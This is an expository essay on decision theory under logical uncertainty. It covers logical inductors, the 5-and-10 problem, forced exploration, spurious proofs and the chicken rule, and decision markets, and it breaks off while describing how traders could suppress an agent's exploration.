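# Exploration and Learning in Decision Theory under Logical Uncertainty

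## What does it mean to learn about a decision when the uncertainty is about logic?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given what it believes and values. Most of it treats uncertainty as ignorance of the outside world, such as whether it will rain. A newer branch, much of it developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deals with agents that are also ignorant of mathematical facts, including facts about their own programs. Such an agent can improve at a type of decision by facing it many times. But it sees results only for the actions it takes, so it may have to explore, which means taking an action to learn its result rather than because it looks best. How much an agent needs to explore, and how much it loses by exploring, depends on what "learning" can mean when the unknown facts are logical ones.

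Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about statements that logic or computation already settles but that the reasoner has not yet worked out. Suppose a friend offers, for 15 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if the decimal digit of pi at position 10^1,000,000 is a 7. The digit is not random, but a buyer who cannot compute it before the offer lapses should value the ticket at about 10 cents, because roughly one digit in ten is a 7, and should therefore decline. The same ticket on the third decimal digit would be worth nothing, because anyone can check that the digit is a 1.

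In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish logical uncertainty from ordinary ignorance by imagining a computer whose algorithm we know. We might be unsure of its output because the input came from a coin toss we did not see, and thinking longer won't help. Or we might know the input but not have had time to work out what the program does, in which case thinking alone should change our beliefs. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for the second kind of uncertainty. It requires that if X implies Y, then Y is at least as probable as X. If the program in fact outputs 7 on a known input, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it does, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the output as of the sum.

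An agent that is a deterministic program is in this second position with respect to its own choice. "This program outputs 10" is a statement about what a computation returns, like a statement about a digit of pi, and it is true or false before the program starts running. The agent could find out which by running its program to the end, but doing so would be making the decision. Until then, it can assign a probability to each action it might take.

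### Logical induction as a market

To reason with such probabilities, the agent needs a standard for judging them before the truth is known. Garrabrant and colleagues supply one by treating beliefs as prices. Every sentence in a formal language has a share that is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ, and must buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents represents a 75% probability that the sentence is true.

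A trader is a betting strategy that places orders at these prices, based on the day and the price history. In one example from the paper, the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and Goldbach's conjecture (an unproved claim about prime numbers) at 98 cents. A trader that uses some arithmetic and treats Goldbach's conjecture as overpriced buys four shares of the first, sells three of the second and sells one of the third, for a net outlay of $2.47.

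The deductive process, a growing list of proved sentences, settles the bets. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner can consult the list, but the goal is to set sensible prices for bets on sentences well before their proofs appear.

Garrabrant and colleagues compute a trader's net worth on each day under every assignment of true and false that is still compatible, by simple Boolean rules, with the sentences proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below and unbounded above, meaning that its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. Suppose the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. A trader who bought one share a day could lose only what it spent before the sentence was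 proved, and would make 50 cents every day after that.

The logical induction criterion rules this out by requiring that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor. The criterion weakens an older requirement, that a rational person's betting odds should not allow a bookmaker to guarantee a profit, by considering only bookmakers with limited computing time. Meeting the older requirement in full would take logical omniscience, because a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks.

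A trader is "efficiently computable" if a program can produce its strategy for day n in a number of steps that grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Garrabrant and colleagues chose this bound partly for convenience, and note that a stricter one would give a faster but less capable inductor. The nth digit of pi can be computed in time polynomial in n, so a trader could compute it on day n and exploit a price of 10 cents. The 10% figure applies to digits that traders can't compute in the time available. The paper's formal example therefore uses, on day n, the digit at position Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any exponential.

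A second restriction is that traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices, which matters for anything that reasons about itself. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable, because they would buy without limit at any lower price and sell without limit at 50 cents or above. If a trader's orders change continuously from buying to selling, there is always some price in between at which it does neither. An agent that consults the market about its own action creates the same kind of loop, which the framework can handle without contradiction because traders' strategies are continuous.

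The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The construction can find prices at which any given trader would not trade. As the days pass, it combines more and more traders into one and sets prices at which this combined trader would not trade.

### What the guarantees cover

Almost everything that Garrabrant and colleagues prove about logical inductors concerns sequences of sentences, one per day, as the number of days goes to infinity. For example, a program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no general proof of this exists, and take enormously long to run. For each n, the sentence "on input n the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program. These sentences are quick to write down even though they are slow to check. A logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n tends to $1, however long the checking takes,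 because otherwise a trader could keep buying underpriced shares and wait for the sentences to be proved. Where there is no pattern to find, the price tends to the frequency with which the sentences are true. Prices for sentences saying that an Ackermann-position digit is 7 settle near 10 cents, provided no method available to the traders picks out a subsequence in which 7s are more or less common.

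The result closest to learning from experience applies when sentences come one after another and a polynomial-time machine can find out whether the earlier ones were true before the price of the next is due. The average gap between price and truth then goes to zero, and the same holds on any infinite subsequence that has this kind of feedback and that a trader could pick out. One would want this from an agent that repeatedly makes the same type of decision and sees the results.

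A logical inductor's guarantees concern its long-run behaviour on patterns that some trader can recognise, and they don't cover particular days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so one could set every price to zero on day 23 and the criterion would still hold. There is no useful bound on how long convergence takes, and they acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical and is not a method for making decisions. The theory therefore offers no assurance about any individual choice to an agent that faces only a handful of important ones.

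Researchers still use logical induction as an account of what good reasoning could look like, not as software. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses it for programs that can read each other's source code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if it can prove that its opponent will. In this game, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot's test is yes-or-no, and an agent facing an unfamiliar program may have to act before it has any proof. For that situation, Levine proposes using the price that logical induction assigns to "the opponent cooperates" as a degree of confidence that the agent can revise as proofs come in. An agent can also use these prices for sentences about its own program, although it then has some influence over which sentence is true.

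### From conditional contracts to decisions

The agent faces a sequence of decisions, one per round. On round n it takes an action Aₙ and receives a payoff Uₙ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Both are outputs of definite computations, so sentences about them have prices beforehand and the deductive process eventually settles them. It is usually assumed to do so before the next round begins.

To choose, the agent needs an estimate of the payoff given each action. A conditional contract provides it. This is a bet that becomes void, with all stakes returned, if its condition turns out false. The market needs no new kind of share for this, because a trader can assemble the contract from ordinary ones. Take a round in which the agent can go left or right, and in which it either wins (payoff 1) or does not (payoff 0). Suppose the prices are these:

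| Sentence about round n | Price |
|---|---|
| The agent goes left | 60 cents |
| The agent goes left and wins | 42 cents |
| The agent goes right | 40 cents |
| The agent goes right and wins | 32 cents |

The conditional probability of winning is the price of the joint sentence divided by the price of the condition. For left that is 42/60, or 0.70, and for right it is 32/40, or 0.80. The agent goes right, even though the market prices implied it was more likely to go left.

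Now suppose a trader thinks that 0.80 is too low. It can make a bet on winning, at a price of 80 cents, that applies only if the agent goes right. To do this, it buys one share of "goes right and wins" for 32 cents and sells 0.8 of a share of "goes right" for 0.8 × 40 = 32 cents, so the two trades together cost nothing. If the agent goes left, both sentences are false and no money changes hands. If the agent goes right, the trader owes 80 cents, and it collects a dollar only if the agent wins.

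Payoffs with more than two possible values need one further step. Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value of an unknown quantity X by cutting the range from 0 to 1 into k equal steps and averaging the prices of "X > 0", "X > 1/k", "X > 2/k" and so on up to "X > (k−1)/k". If X is certainly one half and k is 10, the first five sentences have price 1 and the rest price 0, and the average is 0.5, as it should be. On day n they use k = n, so the estimate becomes finer as time goes on. Putting conditional prices in place of plain ones gives the conditional expectation Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a), and the standard agent is then a one-line rule:

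Aₙ = the action a for which Eₙ(Uₙ | Aₙ = a) is highest.

The division in this recipe can give a conditional probability above 1, because early prices can be incoherent. In the paper's example, a joint sentence is priced at 12 cents on day 17 while its condition is priced at 1 cent, which would make the conditional probability 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues cap the ratio at 1 and, for convenience, also set it to 1 when the condition's price is zero. They prove that a logical inductor conditioned on a fixed sentence, or on a growing set of sentences, is again a logical inductor for the original axioms plus those sentences. This result is of limited help to the agent because its conditions change every round, and the condition is false for each action it does not take. Adding such a false condition to the axioms makes them inconsistent. Any prices then satisfy the logical induction criterion,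 because eventually no possible world remains in which to count a trader's profits.

The rule above is a form of evidential decision theory, which ranks each action by the outcome one would expect on learning that one takes it. Causal decision theory ranks each action by what it would cause, holding fixed whatever the action cannot influence. The two agree in many everyday choices. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that two standard formulations of decision theory fail to describe an ideal procedure for artificial systems to approximate. One of the more promising directions they name is logical counterfactuals, a way of reasoning about what would follow if a computation had a different output from the one it has.

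The repeated setting also resembles the two-armed bandit, a classic problem in statistics and machine learning. A gambler repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown average payouts, and has to balance exploiting the lever that has paid better so far against exploring the other in case it pays more.

### The 5-and-10 problem

The simplest test for the standard agent is a choice between taking 5 and taking 10. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) defines the payoff as Uₙ = Aₙ/10, so taking 5 yields 0.5 and taking 10 yields 1. The agent takes 5 if its expected payoff given 5 is higher than its expected payoff given 10, and otherwise it takes 10. If its estimates are accurate, it compares 0.5 with 1 and takes 10.

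An agent choosing between 5 and 10 by reasoning about its own program may wrongly conclude that taking the 10 would go badly, take the 5 for that reason, and so never test the conclusion. When a reader of *Decision Theory* (2018), by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, objected that people make this choice without trouble, Demski replied with a case in which the error is harmless. Suppose you know that you take the 10, and you ask what would have happened if you had taken the 5. If you consider only external consequences, you would have got 5. If you also consider yourself, you run into a contradiction, because you are not the sort of person who takes the 5, and you may end up with an absurd prediction, such as that you would have to be blind. This does no harm, since you take the 10 anyway. But an agent could instead know that it takes the 5 and make equally absurd predictions about the 10, which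 keep it from switching.

Demski grants that it is hard to see a human getting stuck like this. People separate themselves from the world they are choosing about almost without effort. Formal reasoners that treat themselves as part of the world do not do this automatically, and building the separation in by hand assumes that someone already knows where the boundary between the reasoner and the world is.

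In a bandit problem, the payout of the lever the gambler leaves alone is an ordinary unknown fact, so it makes sense to ask what he would have got by pulling it. It is harder to ask what would have happened if a deterministic program that outputs 5 had output 10. For that program, "the program outputs 10" is a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a good reasoner should give sensible answers to questions like this, and describe their own algorithm's record on them as "interesting but unclear".

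The standard agent may never learn to take the 10, even if it faces the same decision repeatedly. A logical inductor corrects its prices on recognisable patterns, and a payoff equal to the action divided by ten is a very simple pattern. But a contract conditional on an action is void whenever the agent doesn't take that action. If the agent never takes the 10, the contract conditional on taking it is void every time, so its price need not be corrected.

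## Why force an agent to take actions it thinks are worse?

Garrabrant constructs a logical inductor with which the standard agent takes the 5 instead of the 10 in every round. The inductor's estimate of the value of taking the 10 is too low, and it stays too low because the agent never takes the 10. The usual fix is to force the agent to explore.

### The wealthy trader

The construction follows the ordinary recipe for a logical inductor, but gives a single trader most of the money at the start. Each round then goes like this:

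1. The wealthy trader spends everything it has on conditional contracts. Its orders hold the expected payoff given 5 at 0.5, which is correct, and the expected payoff given 10 at 0, which is wrong. No other trader has enough money to move these prices much.
2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the 5.
3. The payoff is 0.5, as the trader bet, so it loses nothing on the contracts conditional on taking the 5.
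4. The contracts conditional on taking the 10 are void, and the trader gets its stakes back.
5. The trader enters the next round as rich as before and places the same bets.

Suppose another trader has worked out that the 10 really pays 1. It can buy shares in "the agent takes the 10 and receives 1" for almost nothing, but the agent takes the 5, so the shares turn out worthless. No trader can profit from the error, however many rounds it tries, so the logical induction criterion allows the error.

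Garrabrant notes that if the deductive process takes longer than one round to settle the bets, the trader can use the same trick on a subsequence of rounds spaced far enough apart for each round's bets to settle before the next.

This proves only that some logical inductors fail. A reader of Garrabrant's post asked whether one very rich trader represents the underlying difficulty. A respondent said that the dynamics of logical inductors are hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often fall back on something like worst-case analysis. The respondent expected problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but called that a difficult question.

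Another commenter pointed out that this example has an easier solution. The payoff rule is so simple that "if the agent takes the 10, it receives 1" has a short proof. A logical inductor that respected the basic logical relations between sentences, and gave probability 1 to everything already proved, would correctly estimate the payoff of taking the 10. The commenter agreed that this solution is limited. In the cases of interest, the agent lacks the computing power to prove what an action's payoff is, so it needs data from earlier rounds to generalise from.

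### Why doubt about one's own action is not enough

A possible alternative is just to keep the agent unsure what it will do. If the market always gave "the agent takes the 10" a probability of at least some small positive ε, the conditional expectation would never involve dividing by zero. The same reader similarly suggested bringing in traders before each decision with enough money to keep every action's probability at ε or more, so that the wealthy trader would lose money on its bad bets.

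But the wealthy trader pays only if the agent actually takes the 10. If the market puts the chance of that at 5% and the agent takes the 5 anyway, the contracts are still void. A logical inductor also can't hold the price at 5% indefinitely if the agent never takes the 10, because a trader could sell shares in "the agent takes the 10" for 5 cents each, round after round, and never pay out. The added traders would need endless new money to defend that price.

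A similar exchange took place under Demski and Garrabrant's post. The forum user Gurkenglas suggested that an "inconsequential grain of uncertainty" might solve the 5-and-10 problem, and described an agent that outputs a probability distribution in which neither option has probability zero. Garrabrant answered that this was a grain of exploration, because such an agent actually takes the 10 with some small probability. He said that uncertainty alone would be worse, because it would not be justified.

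### Exploring by predicting oneself

Garrabrant describes a fix called ε-exploration, in which the agent takes each available action with probability ε regardless of its estimates. This requires randomness, but the agent is a deterministic program. It can get a substitute for randomness from the market's predictions about itself.

Consider a program that goes left if the price of "this program goes left" is below 50 cents, and otherwise goes right. If the price were above 51 cents on infinitely many days, the program would go right on all of them, and a trader who sold "goes left" on those days would keep at least 51 cents each time and never pay out. The criterion forbids such unlimited, risk-free profit. If the price were below 49 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could profit in the same way by buying. The price must therefore tend to 50 cents. The program's direction each day depends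 on whether the price is above or below 50 cents, by a margin that shrinks towards zero, and no efficient trader can reliably profit from guessing it.

The resulting sequence resembles coin tosses in some respects. The share of lefts comes arbitrarily close to one half infinitely often, both overall and on any subsequence of days that is easy to compute. But it need not converge to one half, and the program may go left many times in a row. Replacing the 50-cent threshold with ε gives a biased coin, and the price of "goes left" tends to ε.

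The exploring agent adds two such rules to the standard one. For a choice between left and right, where each round ends in a win or a loss:

- if the price of "the agent goes left" is below ε, go left;
- if the price of "the agent goes right" is below ε, go right;
- otherwise, go whichever way has the higher conditional probability of winning.

Suppose going left always wins and going right wins half the time. Without the first two rules, the agent could go right forever. The market might assign a one-half chance of winning if the agent goes right and a near-zero chance if it goes left. Since the agent never goes left, nothing would correct the estimate for left.

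With those rules, an agent that keeps going right becomes predictable, and traders drive down the price of "goes left". Once the price drops below ε, the agent goes left and wins, and the traders who bet against winning on the left must pay those who bet on it. As this repeats, the conditional probability of winning given left has to rise towards 1, because otherwise a trader could make unlimited profit from the error. Under the third rule, the agent then compares 1 with one half and goes left.

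From then on, going right is the neglected action. If the price of "goes right" stayed well above ε, the agent would always go left and traders could profit by selling. If it stayed well below ε, the agent would always go right and they could profit by buying. So the price settles at ε, and the agent goes left with probability 1 − ε. With ε at 1%, it wins about 99.5% of its rounds, compared with all of them for an agent that always went left and half for the stuck agent.

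In the 5-and-10 problem, the same rules bankrupt the wealthy trader. Each time the agent explores and takes the 10, the contracts that price it at 0 settle, and the trader loses money it can't recover elsewhere. Garrabrant states that this agent converges to choosing the 10 on all but a proportion ε of rounds. More exactly, the lower density of taking the 5 is at most ε, so the share of rounds on which the agent takes the 5 keeps returning to about ε or less. The claim covers only the lower density because the pseudorandom sequence can have long runs.

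Exploration therefore serves two purposes. It keeps each action's probability away from zero, so that conditional expectations are defined, and it makes the contracts on each action settle, so that those expectations become accurate. Any positive probability is enough to define the expectations, but the contracts on an action settle only if the agent takes it. Garrabrant considers this fix seriously flawed. If an agent makes many different decisions, taking a bad action with probability ε could lead to disaster. An action may also turn out differently when a rule forces it than when the agent chooses it, notably when others are predicting the agent. The exploration rate doesn't have to stay fixed at ε, but it can't shrink in just any way.

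### Spurious proofs and the chicken rule

Researchers had already studied a version of this problem in agents that reason by proof. They were working on updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent considers what would follow if its own algorithm behaved in different ways. In a model by Vladimir Slepnev, the agent searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic of statements such as "if the agent takes the 10, it receives 10", and takes the action with the highest proved payoff.

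If Peano arithmetic can prove that the agent won't take the 10, it can also prove "if the agent takes the 10, it receives 0", or the same sentence with any other payoff, because, again, anything follows from a contradiction. A statement that is provable only because its "if" part is provably false is called a spurious counterfactual.

An agent can talk itself into the 5 in this way by means of Löb's theorem. The theorem says that if Peano arithmetic proves "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" about some sentence, then it proves the sentence itself. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, sets out the argument line by line. In outline:

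1. Suppose there is a proof that the agent takes the 5.
2. Then there is a proof that it does not take the 10.
3. So there is also a proof that if it takes the 10, it receives 0.
4. The agent finds this proof, compares 5 with 0, and takes the 5.

Peano arithmetic can formalize these steps, so it proves that if there is a proof that the agent takes the 5, the agent does take it. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic then proves outright that the agent takes the 5. Assuming that Peano arithmetic proves only true things, the agent takes the 5. The argument is valid, and the claim about the 10, though it sounds false, is technically true because the agent acts on it.

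Step 4 requires the agent to know that it would find a proof of "taking the 10 yields 0" before any proof of a different payoff for the 10. Without this requirement, the same argument would also prove that the agent takes the 10, a contradiction. Demski gave the same explanation when a reader of Demski and Garrabrant's post asked why the argument favours the 5. In the simplest version, the program checks for a proof that the 5 is better before checking for one that the 10 is better, and reversing the order would lead it to take the 10. A program that acts on whichever proof it finds first still has to search in some order. People who build theorem provers don't usually think of the search order as affecting which theorems are true, so they could easily build one that happens to favour the 5.

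Someone could also supply the bad proof on purpose. The forum user cousin_it (2012) described such a case in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, and credited Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs threaten this kind of agent. The agent receives a proof as input. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it solves the problem itself. Checking validity doesn't protect the agent, because a malicious proof searcher can give it a proof that is both valid and spurious.

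Vladimir Nesov's remedy is known as the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Before it looks for payoffs, the agent checks whether it can prove that it will not take a particular action. If it can, it takes that action at once.

Suppose Peano arithmetic proved "if the agent takes the 10, it receives 0". From the payoff rule alone, it also proves that if the agent takes the 10, it receives 10. The agent can't receive both, so Peano arithmetic would prove that it doesn't take the 10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the 10, and Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. If Peano arithmetic is sound, then, no such proof exists. The agent finds only the correct payoffs and takes the 10.

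The rule that forces the neglected action therefore never comes into play. Garrabrant calls ε-exploration the analogous fix for logical inductors, but an agent that uses it does take the worse action, repeatedly. Including the rule in the program is enough for the proof-based agent because a sound proof system can't prove a statement that the agent's own program would make false. But a market's prices can be wrong, and traders correct them only by collecting on bets that settle.

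### Is the rule needed at all?

Benson-Tilsen proves that, for one class of agents, playing chicken is the only approach that guarantees the best result. These agents have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether any given statement is provable. For each action, they go through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. Benson-Tilsen shows that the recorded payoff is always either the true one or the first on the list. If an agent provably doesn't take an action, every payoff is provable for that action, so the agent records the first one.

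The outcome can therefore depend on where each list starts. In the 5-and-10 problem, with ties going to the 10, the theorem implies that the agent takes the 5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the 10 is below both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the 5. For example, it takes the 5 if it tries 0 first for the 10 and 5 first for the 5, but it takes the 10 if both lists start with the highest possible payoff. In general, starting every list with the highest possible payoff is the only search order that guarantees the best available action when nothing is known beyond the possible actions and payoffs. This order works like the chicken rule. If the agent could prove that it won't take an action, it could also prove that the action yields the maximum payoff, so it would take that action.

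This helps make sense of a reply to Garrabrant's post that says agents with halting oracles don't need the chicken rule. The commenter concluded that the problem of untaken actions seems to lie in the approximation, not in the ideal being approximated. In the discussion of Demski and Garrabrant's post, Demski describes a suitable agent, which looks for the proof with the highest payoff instead of acting on any proof it finds. He calls this "a pretty good tool" for proof-based agents, though he mentions another problem that defeats it. This agent has no separate chicken rule because looking for the highest payoff serves the same purpose, so the reply is compatible with Benson-Tilsen's theorem.

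The chicken rule works less well for agents without oracles. Garrabrant points out that the rule is meant for deductively closed systems, which prove everything that follows from the statements they prove. A program that searches for proofs haphazardly might prove "I take the 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever proving "I take the 5", which would trigger the rule. It could then use the longer sentence to complete the Löbian argument. A logical inductor isn't deductively closed at any finite time either.

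Benson-Tilsen has further reservations about playing chicken. It seems to sabotage the agent's self-knowledge, and it isn't clear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that reason with probabilities. In one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, the obvious translation, which is to immediately take any action that has probability 0, may only force the action's probability to be infinitesimal (greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number).

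Gurkenglas wanted ε to be infinitesimal. The agent would then never explore, but the nonzero probability of exploring would prevent it from dividing by zero. Garrabrant compared this to giving the agent a private, infinite string of random bits and telling it to explore if every bit is 0. If the bits are also guaranteed to affect nothing else in the world, the agent can ask what would follow from each exploratory action. He argued that this amounts to giving the agent a causal counterfactual, with the boundary between agent and world specified by hand.

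To show what can go wrong when that boundary is in the wrong place, Garrabrant gave the agent a twin with identical source code. Each chooses between 5 and 10, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Let p be the agent's probability of taking the 10. Because the twins choose alike, the agent can prove that its payoff is 5 + 5p, which favours the 10. By Löb's theorem it can also prove that its twin takes the 5, which makes its payoff 5 − 5p and favours the 5. He assumed that an agent with two conflicting formulas defaults to the 5, so both twins take the 5, as the Löbian argument needed. The small amount of exploration protected the agent from spurious proofs about itself, but not from those about its twin.

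### Is exploration a hack?

Some researchers regard forced exploration as a hack. They think a correct theory of decisions shouldn't require a trembling hand, the game theorist's term for a small chance of making a move by mistake. An agent that is still thinking is naturally uncertain about its choice, because it could still find a good argument for any of the options, and these researchers think a better theory would need only this uncertainty.

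The obvious objection to calling exploration a hack is that so much of the theory of learning depends on it. In bandit problems, for example, nearly all the standard algorithms deliberately try levers that look worse, because a good lever with unlucky early results can keep its low estimate if the agent never tries it again.

The critics reply that a bandit problem has many rounds, so a gambler who tries an unpromising lever may use what he learns in later rounds. A decision that occurs only once has no later rounds, so exploration serves only to give meaning to "what would happen if I took the other action", and they still consider it a hack for that purpose. Others are content to rely on exploration for now. They see how an agent avoids dogmatic beliefs as a separate question from what its counterfactuals should be.

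Garrabrant's example mostly supports the learners, because the 5-and-10 problem comes up in every round, the price of the 10 is wrong for lack of data, and one correction would improve all later choices. Natural uncertainty would not help, because the wealthy trader loses money only when the agent takes the 10, and an agent can remain unsure until the last moment and still take the 5 every time. But the critics have a point about the form of the repair, because ε-exploration forces the worse action as often in the millionth round as in the first, long after a gambler would have learned what he needed.

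How much an agent must explore also depends on what it may assume. People rarely need to try an action to know it would be bad, because they assume the world follows fairly simple rules and extrapolate from them. Logic alone doesn't justify that extrapolation, since the world could depart from its usual laws to reward anyone who jumps into a sewer. An agent that admitted this possibility could rule it out only by jumping. The logical induction criterion includes no assumption that payoffs follow simple rules, so a guarantee that covers every logical inductor requires the agent to try some actions that actually fail.

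### The same problem in decision markets

Economists and computer scientists encountered this difficulty with human forecasters. In a decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed, experts bet on the results of each available action. The decision maker picks the action with the best forecast and cancels the bets on the others.

*Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives an example in which a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market currently gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes that A's chance is actually 70% and that B's figure is right. If she reports this honestly, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing, because experts are paid for improving a forecast and B's was already right. She does better by pushing B's figure below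 70%. The manager then hires A, and the expert is paid for improving the forecast about A.

Chen and colleagues study an expert who considers one report at a time. They prove that a payment rule can make honesty strictly the expert's best policy if and only if the decision maker gives every action a positive probability, whatever the final forecasts are.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that some action has no chance of being chosen and that two experts disagree only about that action. Nobody will ever observe its result, so both experts expect the same payment from any given report. If honesty were strictly best for both, each would expect to earn more from her own report than from the other's. That is impossible if their expectations match, so at least one of them expects to earn at least as much by giving the other's report. The same problem arises with the untaken 10, where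 traders' profits take the place of payments to experts.

The condition is sufficient because we can take any payment rule that rewards honesty in an ordinary prediction market and divide the payment by the probability of the chosen action. If that action had a 1% chance of being chosen, the expert's score is multiplied by 100. The probability cancels out in expectation, so her expected total doesn't depend on which action is likely to be chosen, and she has no reason to try to influence the decision.

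The multiplier also has a drawback, because the largest sum the decision maker might owe grows as it reduces the chance of a bad action. If that chance can come arbitrarily close to zero, the possible loss has no limit. A logical inductor has no such multiplier and relies on repetition. With a fixed ε, the contracts on every action settle infinitely often, so even small losses from a wrong price eventually add up to more than any trader has.

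Later work looks for ways around the theorem. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) objects that randomising makes the decision maker choose actions forecast to be worse, and that small probabilities make the rewards highly variable. It proposes asking the experts to forecast a proxy, so that the decision maker can choose the best action without randomising. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) describes a setting where randomising is unnecessary. Participants report simultaneously, without seeing each other's reports, so none of them can tell which decision the combined reports will lead to. Under certain technical conditions, every decision then has a positive probability from each participant's point of view, and honesty is strictly best. Uncertainty about the decision does help here, because the participants don't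 know what it will be, whereas the wealthy trader knows that the agent will take the 5.

A public argument about decision markets in 2025 raised many of the same issues. Hanson calls government by such markets "futarchy". In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight (2025) objected that bets conditional on an action show what to expect on learning that the action was taken, which can differ from what it would cause. Suppose that replacing Elon Musk would slightly help Tesla, but that the chair of its board may secretly want to ruin him. News that she had fired him would suggest that she did want to ruin him and might go on to damage the company. Bets conditional on the firing could then predict a lower share price, even though the firing itself would raise it.

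Dynomight gives an example in which letting the market make the decision doesn't avoid this problem. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. When betting ends, the organiser flips whichever coin has the higher price, pays a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better coin to flip, but a contract on B is worth more. The buyer wins if B always lands heads, but if it always lands tails, other bettors may find out and push its price below A's, in which case the buyer gets a refund.

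Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payouts can solve this, as long as the market refunds bets whenever the final price is below some cut-off. Two sets of beliefs can agree about every case in which the bet goes ahead but differ about the cases in which it is refunded. A bettor would pay the same for a contract under either set, because its expected return is the same, even though the two sets imply different chances of heads. The argument has the same structure as Chen and colleagues' proof.

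*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes an experiment in which Bolton Bailey tried the coins in a real market. The organiser revealed the nature of coin B 24 hours before betting closed. Hanson reports in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that traders had by then bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but that the closing prices were accurate.

Hanson accepts that such prices can be badly biased. He argues that the bias arises only when new information comes out after traders set prices and someone then uses that information to decide. He advises letting people with inside knowledge trade, and announcing the timing of a decision just before making it. If the timing is uncertain, he would hold a market at each possible moment, with "wait" as one of the options. He adds that prices conditional on random decisions also avoid the problem.

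One commenter on Dynomight's post argued that the market could still rank the best option first, even if its prices for unlikely options were a poor guide to their value. A bettor can afford to overpay for an option that is unlikely to go ahead, because she will probably get her money back. But once her own bids might cause it to go ahead, she has to care what it is worth. The same commenter suspected, though, that a rich enough manipulator could make the market choose an inferior option and keep choosing it, because bets on the better option would never settle and better-informed traders could never win the manipulator's money. Garrabrant's wealthy trader does this. Hanson's advice about timing wouldn't stop it, since the manipulation doesn't depend on new information. Making occasional decisions at random would stop it, because the manipulator would have to pay out each time the better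 option was chosen.

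## Must exploration go on forever, and how rare can it be?

Exploring at a fixed rate ε bankrupts the wealthy trader, but the agent keeps losing payoff forever. With ε at 1%, Garrabrant's exploring agent takes the 5 instead of the 10 about 10,000 times in a million rounds, losing half a unit of payoff each time. It would do better to explore less over time, but if it cuts back too fast, the trader doesn't go bankrupt.

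### Two conflicting demands

The exploration rate has to meet two demands. The agent must explore enough to ruin any trader that keeps a good action untried by betting that it would go badly. It must also explore so little that, in the limit, it loses no value by exploring. If actions have only short-term effects, any rate that tends to zero meets the second demand. (If some action could destroy all later value, the demands would contradict each other, because the first requires the agent to take that action and the second forbids it.)

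If the agent explores with probability 2⁻ⁿ in round n, its chance of acting on its best estimate tends to 1, but it explores too rarely. The expected number of explorations over all time is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and after round 10 the chance that the agent ever explores again is less than one in a thousand. A trader with enough money to survive a few losses can therefore go on betting against the 10 forever.

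A rate of 1/n looks better. It also tends to zero, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no upper limit. The sum grows roughly as the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, so in a million rounds the agent explores about 14 times instead of 10,000, and loses about 7 units of payoff instead of 5,000. A trader that bets against the 10 in every round still faces infinitely many explorations, and its money runs out.

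### Betting only on powers of 2

But a trader doesn't have to bet in every round. Suppose it bets against the good action only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The agent explores in those rounds with probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which is the sequence that failed before. Even if the exploration were truly random, there would be a 29% chance that the agent explored in none of these rounds. The market can price the action correctly in all the other rounds without the trader losing any money. The agent may therefore do badly in every round that is a power of 2, and those could be the rounds where the choice matters most.

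The agent's exploration isn't truly random, which gives traders a further opening. The agent explores when the price of an action falls below a threshold, so traders who hold the price up can stop it from exploring at all. Garrabrant described how three traders could do this on a sparse set of rounds, to an agent that chooses between left and right and uses the threshold 1/n:

- The first trader has almost all the money. In the chosen rounds, it holds the expected payoff of going left at 0.
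- The second trader buys shares in "the agent goes left", which keeps their price just above the threshold.
- The third trader holds the expected payoff of going right very slightly above 0, so the agent prefers right.

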